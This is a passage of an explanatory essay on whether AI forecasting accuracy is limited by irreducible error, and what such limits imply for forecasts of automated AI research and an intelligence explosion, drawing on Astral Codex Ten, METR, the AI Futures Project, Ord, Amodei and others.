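- If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals, it will reach 65.
- If the best forecasters are as far from perfection as the best human chess players, it will reach about 85.

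Astral Codex Ten illustrates what these scores would mean with a hypothetical market that gives an event a 50% chance. If the event is going to happen, the three AI forecasters would, on average, give it a 54%, 56% and 62% chance.

These small improvements in the average could come from forecasts that differ much more from the market's. A well-calibrated forecaster could produce the 54% average by answering 64% on half of such questions and 36% on the other half. It would have given a forecast of 64% to 64% of the events that happen and 36% to the rest, so its average forecast for those events would be 54%. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for all three estimates.

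| Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce this average | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

A company deciding whether to build a factory might well choose differently at 74% than at 26%. But even the most optimistic of these forecasters would often be wrong, and their expected Brier score would be about three-quarters of the market's.

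### Problems with the estimates

All three estimates are based on the assumption that a past improvement will happen again. This is a reasonable way to guess, but it can't show how much information is missing or where the error floor is. The number in the first estimate also comes from sports and films, although Alexander had just argued that sports are a poor guide to geopolitics.

The other two estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls "something of an advertisement". A reviewer told him that 40 might be more realistic. If the score is 40, Samotsvety's lead over other professionals would shrink from 15 points to 5, and the second estimate would fall from 65 to 45. The chess estimate uses three times that lead, so it would fall from about 85 to about 55.

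The score of 35 for professionals is uncertain too. It refers to Metaculus's Pros, and Hatch says they are not the same as Good Judgment's superforecasters, whom the company selects separately and who work in teams. If those teams score well above 35, there is less room above the best human forecasters than the Pros' score suggests.

Alexander admits he guessed some of the scores with rough calculations and relied more and more on AI for them. The scale is also logarithmic, so a 20-point gain is a larger real improvement at the bottom than at the top. He says most of this distortion affects scores below zero, which his estimates don't use.

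The chess comparison has a more basic problem. When computers first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn advantage was enough to make up the difference for the human. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts today's figure at 2.4 pawns and rounds it up to 3, reasoning that computers are probably still improving. He then says that three pawns is about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster, and applies that ratio to forecasters.

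Some readers of a draft objected that chess is unusually easy for AI to learn, because a program can play millions of games against itself. Alexander replies that he is asking how far the best people are from perfect play, not how easily a machine could get there. But chess players can see the whole board, so all their errors are reducible. Forecasters lack information that no amount of thinking would supply, and we can't learn from chess how much of their error this causes.

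Chess shows that being the best in the world is weak evidence of being near a limit. Grandmasters had studied the game for generations and had strong incentives to improve, yet much better play turned out to be possible. The same could be true of forecasting. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best people at about 70%. That seems a fair expression of his uncertainty, but it doesn't follow from the three estimates.

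He also suggests that some questions involve almost no irreducible uncertainty. For example, he thinks someone who perfectly understood AI and economics could be nearly certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. This is less convincing, because the answer may also depend on wars that haven't started and laws nobody has proposed. Nobody will be able to check for decades.

### How skill extends the range of forecasts

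The tournament that first identified superforecasters provides better evidence of room for improvement. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran it in the early 2010s. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the tournament's best-known team. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not about as well 300 days ahead as other participants could 60 days ahead.

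The other participants could not have been close to the error floor, even at 60 days. Events are normally harder to predict 300 days ahead than 60 days ahead, because more can happen in between. If superforecasters could do as well at 300 days as the other participants did at 60, a better forecaster should have been able to do better than those participants at 60 days.

A random walk shows how large the difference could be. Its variance over 300 days is five times its variance over 60 days, so the lowest possible squared error is also five times as large. If one forecaster's squared error at 60 days equals another's at 300 days, at least four-fifths of the first forecaster's error must be reducible. This is only an illustration, because world events don't follow a random walk exactly and Mellers and colleagues measured discrimination instead of squared error.

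Superforecasters also worked in teams and put more effort into their forecasts, so natural talent can't explain the whole difference. Errors that teamwork and effort can remove are still reducible, so this doesn't affect the error floor. But the finding compares superforecasters with other people, and doesn't show that anyone can extend the range of forecasts by the same amount again.

### Results that would support a plateau

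The Metaculus tournaments could test Alexander's estimates within a few years. On questions that the Pros put at 50%, the three forecasters in his example would lead the Pros by an average of about 4, 6 and 13 points on Metaculus's scale for comparing teams. The leads would be smaller on questions with a more obvious answer. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, a tournament would need about 80 questions to detect a lead of 4 points, and Metaculus already uses more than that.

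If the bots stay within 2 points of the Pros for several years while the language models behind them keep getting better at other work, that would be good evidence of a plateau near the human level. If the bots consistently lead by 4 points or more, that would show that the Pros had been further from the error floor than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. AI could still level off later, but a floor far below the error of trained people would not support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

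Even a long plateau at the human level could come from AI systems copying market prices or other human judgements. The case for an error floor would be stronger if systems that relied on different sources, and never saw a market price, all stopped improving at about the same score. It would be stronger still if combining their forecasts with one another's or with the market's no longer improved accuracy, and neither did extra research time or new kinds of data.

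Researchers should also check long-range forecasts separately, because AI systems could stop improving on questions about next month while still getting better at questions about next year. If their forecasts 300 days ahead became as accurate as today's best forecasts 60 days ahead, that would be a large improvement, but it would not show up in short-range scores.

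## Forecasts of rapid AI progress and what error limits imply for them

Most forecasts of rapid AI progress are based on AI taking over the research that produces better AI. Each new system would speed up work on the next, and some researchers think this could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes years of progress within months. These forecasts don't require AI to get much better at predicting events such as elections. Error floors would prevent an intelligence explosion only if the research depended heavily on information that nobody can get in time.

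### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, and has since revised its forecasts several times. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

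In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, the wait for the automated coder is

D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's estimates were D = 5, u = 2 and U = 20, which give a wait of about 21 months. The table keeps these values of D and U and changes only u.

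| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR experiment | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps. Uncertainty about how much AI helps is alone enough to change the forecast date by two and a half years.

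The group also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from time horizons, and got similar dates. Kokotajlo is more confident because the methods agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The forecasts changed much more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to a METR investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that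 a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR's estimate comes from a single company. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that finding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, adds that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change of pace, can explain the data from released models. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

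### Automated research at the AI companies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent case for taking such forecasts seriously. Its co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They say that tentative extrapolations of time horizons suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

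They cite Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can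 complete.

These figures show how much of the work AI does, which is different from how fast research advances. To estimate the effect on speed, Chan and colleagues use a model in which AI already does all the research. Let A be the quality of AI software. Better software supplies more or better AI researchers, but new ideas also get harder to find. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λ − β)

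where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Estimates from three areas of AI research average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes only about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress will be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

Small changes to the inputs reverse this result. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 1, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval for this ratio extends well below 1. The estimates also come from a period when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress counted as software progress may have come from hardware.

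### Slower forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expects much slower change. Its members are AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and accurate forecasters. In LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

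Part of the difference comes from the definition. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could automate AI research and still be worse than good professionals at teaching or negotiating. The survey also predates METR's investigation of Anthropic, and the panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

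Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines a different limit on the pace of progress, the "generation time" an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation doubled capability but took at least three months, capability could grow at most 16-fold in a year.

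Ord therefore thinks that growth is likely to speed up for a while, settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Yann LeCun, often called one of the "godfathers of AI" along with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves, for example from video. LeCun's objection is to one kind of AI, and Ord's is about how long each improvement takes, so accepting either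 doesn't require believing that AI is close to an error floor.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

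Forecasts over shorter periods have been closer, with exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* singles out Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of strong hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. The second mistake was about company behavior, so it is weak evidence about whether people underestimate the technology.

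A more recent example comes from mathematics. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these famous problems. In late November, the newsletter thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

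A newsletter's report isn't enough to establish such an important theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that no added assumption makes the proof trivial. The Clay Institute also waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize. OpenAI has made its own claim about another Millennium Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations. In October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company says the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The 5% forecast was probably too low, but it is too early to count it as a confirmed miss.

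#### Bias or one correlated miss

Some of the experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted doubt that these failures reveal a bias. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a dozen forecasts about them can all fail for the same reason. Suppose forecasters give each of ten results a 10% chance. If the results are independent, the chance that five or more happen is about 1 in 600. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the chance that all ten happen is 10%. Ten failed forecasts might then be little more evidence of bias than one.

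That explanation works best for forecasts made at the same time. Good forecasters revise their expectations after a surprise, so their next forecast should be as likely to be too high as too low. Astral Codex Ten's account suggests that forecasts were too low four years in a row. The chance of this without bias is about 1 in 16, which is moderate evidence of bias. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which may be too conservative in a field where investment and technology are both changing fast.

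*AI 2027* seemed at first to have made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it between 70% and 90%. But according to the November update, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is now speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario predicted it would five months from now.

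These results can be compatible, because benchmark scores and revenue may lag while research speeds up. But in August, the group had found that AI's contribution to research speed was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario. That measure moved to five months ahead within three months, so it is a poor basis for a precise forecast. The change still suggests that *AI 2027* was less wrong about the pace of progress than it looked early in the year.

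Neither record shows where the error floor is. It may have been impossible to tell which research ideas would work, but the Cybench forecasters who ignored a visible trend made a reducible error.

### Work with answers that can be checked

The fourth premise of the argument for a nearby limit is that tasks with unavoidable error make up much of capability. This premise is weakest for code and mathematics, which account for much of the progress in these forecasts. Missing information is rarely the obstacle in these fields, and a computer can check many answers within seconds.

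Checking also makes unreliable systems useful. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. If a computer can check every proof perfectly, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof that the user can identify. The checker doesn't change the system's 99% error rate per attempt, but without it the user would have to find about five correct proofs among 500.

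AI systems can also learn from such checks when developers let a model try a problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. Chan and colleagues say this has made progress in mathematics and coding less dependent on human examples. They expect AI research to benefit too, because agents can quickly test changes to AI systems. Ord warns that performance may level off where no such reward exists. For example, no program can immediately tell whether a new school policy will work.

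Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on some software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects AI to succeed 90% of the time only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. If both forecasts are right, AI will be able to complete enormous projects long before it can do so reliably.

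Tests can also be wrong or incomplete. A program may pass every test and still be too badly organised for anyone to maintain, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work more productive. Such faults are a serious problem for companies that want to use the code, but many are reducible because a better test or a careful reader can find them.

The importance of unavoidable errors depends on how people measure progress. Suppose something unforeseeable ruins one task in 1,000. The best possible system will complete 99.9% of tasks, which looks almost perfect, but it will never average more than 1,000 tasks between failures, so progress on that measure will stop. Ord makes the reverse point that a system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test but could still lack abilities that the test left out.

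### Small advantages over many bets

Event forecasting has an error floor, but a forecaster can gain a lot without having a much lower error rate than other people. Astral Codex Ten takes its estimates of AI forecasting as a reason not to expect miracles, but leaves room for "normal-sized gains". Gains of that size can add up over repeated bets.

Suppose an AI system wins 54% of its bets at even odds and stakes 8% of its capital each time. In 1,000 bets it will typically win 540 and lose 460, so its capital is multiplied by

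1.08⁵⁴⁰ × 0.92⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 25

By the Brier score, the system is hardly better than chance. If it gives each outcome it chooses a 54% probability, its expected score is 0.2484, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its capital still typically grows about 25-fold, although it has an 11% chance of ending up with less than it started with.

The system also needs an accurate estimate of its own win rate. If it actually wins only 51% of the time but keeps staking 8% of its capital, it will typically lose about 80% of its starting capital over the same 1,000 bets. Good calibration can therefore determine whether the system makes or loses a lot of money, even though irreducible error makes it lose nearly half its bets.

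This kind of growth doesn't last long. If the system starts with $10,000 and the market accepts bets of at most $2,000, it reaches that limit when it has $25,000. From then on, it gains an average of $160 per bet, however much capital it has. Rivals may also notice the pattern and adjust their prices until the advantage disappears. The Kalshi trader likewise didn't expect to repeat his success.

A lender approving thousands of loans or a company testing thousands of advertisements could benefit from a small advantage in the same way. But a government deciding whether to go to war can't average out its mistakes. A four-point improvement in its odds may be worthwhile, but it will not make the government reliably right.

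### What intelligence can't speed up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to transform science, but in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he also listed five things that limit what intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Experiments on cells and animals take time, and each may depend on the result of the last.
- Sometimes the data don't exist. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
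- Some systems are chaotic or extremely complex, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people restrict what anyone can try.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

The first three limits resemble late information, missing information and chaos, the sources of error in this debate. Amodei nevertheless predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thought that these limits would constrain AI at first, but that it would later get around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

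A drug project illustrates both sides of his argument. Suppose it takes three years to design a drug and seven to test it on patients. An AI system that designed the drug instantly would shorten the project from ten years to seven, making it only 1.4 times as fast. But if AI also raised the share of drugs that pass their tests from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many successful drugs. Each drug would still take seven years to reach patients, but medicine as a whole would advance much faster.

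Noise makes clinical trials slower and more expensive. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, because the typical error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. More intelligence doesn't change this relation, although a good researcher may find a more precise measurement or a group of patients in whom the effect is larger. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on slow, noisy and costly feedback than progress in AI research does.

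#### Learning from use

Narayanan and Kapoor think this problem extends to much of the economy. They argue that developers can improve AI for real work only by seeing how it performs in use, so each improvement has to wait for people to adopt the last one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates their view by comparing AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's cars, which needed two decades of development with painstaking trials on real roads.

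More thought can't replace trials in hospitals. For example, Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Much of what workers know about their jobs is also unwritten or secret, so AI can't learn it from the internet.

These are good reasons to expect delays outside the laboratory, but many systems can learn from use in parallel. A fleet of 1,000 cars collects in a day what a single car would take almost three years to collect, and every car can then use the result. AI workers could also make better use of slow experiments, even if they were no more insightful than people. Suppose 90% of a company's training experiments fail, and AI workers watching all of them can stop the failures after a tenth of the planned time. The company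 could then run about five times as many experiments on the same computers.

Critics of the normal-technology view add that AI may adapt itself to existing workplaces, whereas factories and offices had to reorganise around earlier technologies. Whether this leads firms to adopt AI faster depends partly on how much risk they and their regulators will accept. Where a mistake could kill someone, they may want years of evidence that a system is reliable, even if it was reliable from the start.

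#### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI research is easier to speed up than medicine, but it also has tasks that may be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability improvements, which increase the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency improvements, which increase how much work AI gets done with the same computing power. Efficiency improvements alone eventually stop helping much, because research has to wait for the tasks AI can't do.

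If people have to do 5% of the work at their present speed, AI can make the whole process at most 20 times as fast, even if it finishes everything else instantly. Unavoidable error could create such a bottleneck if companies needed people to approve decisions whose results AI couldn't predict. But a twentyfold speed-up would still be an extraordinary change, and people could reduce the bottleneck by reviewing only the most important decisions.

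Experiments may be a harder bottleneck to remove. Human and AI researchers alike have to test many ideas because they can't predict which will succeed. If ideas for the largest models require equally large tests, the number of tests a company can run will depend on how many chips it owns. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if experiments needed proportionally more computing power as leading models grew. Researchers don't know whether experiments need this. Small experiments can already predict some results at larger scales, and AI may find better ways to extrapolate from them, but a method that works in a small model can still fail in a large one.
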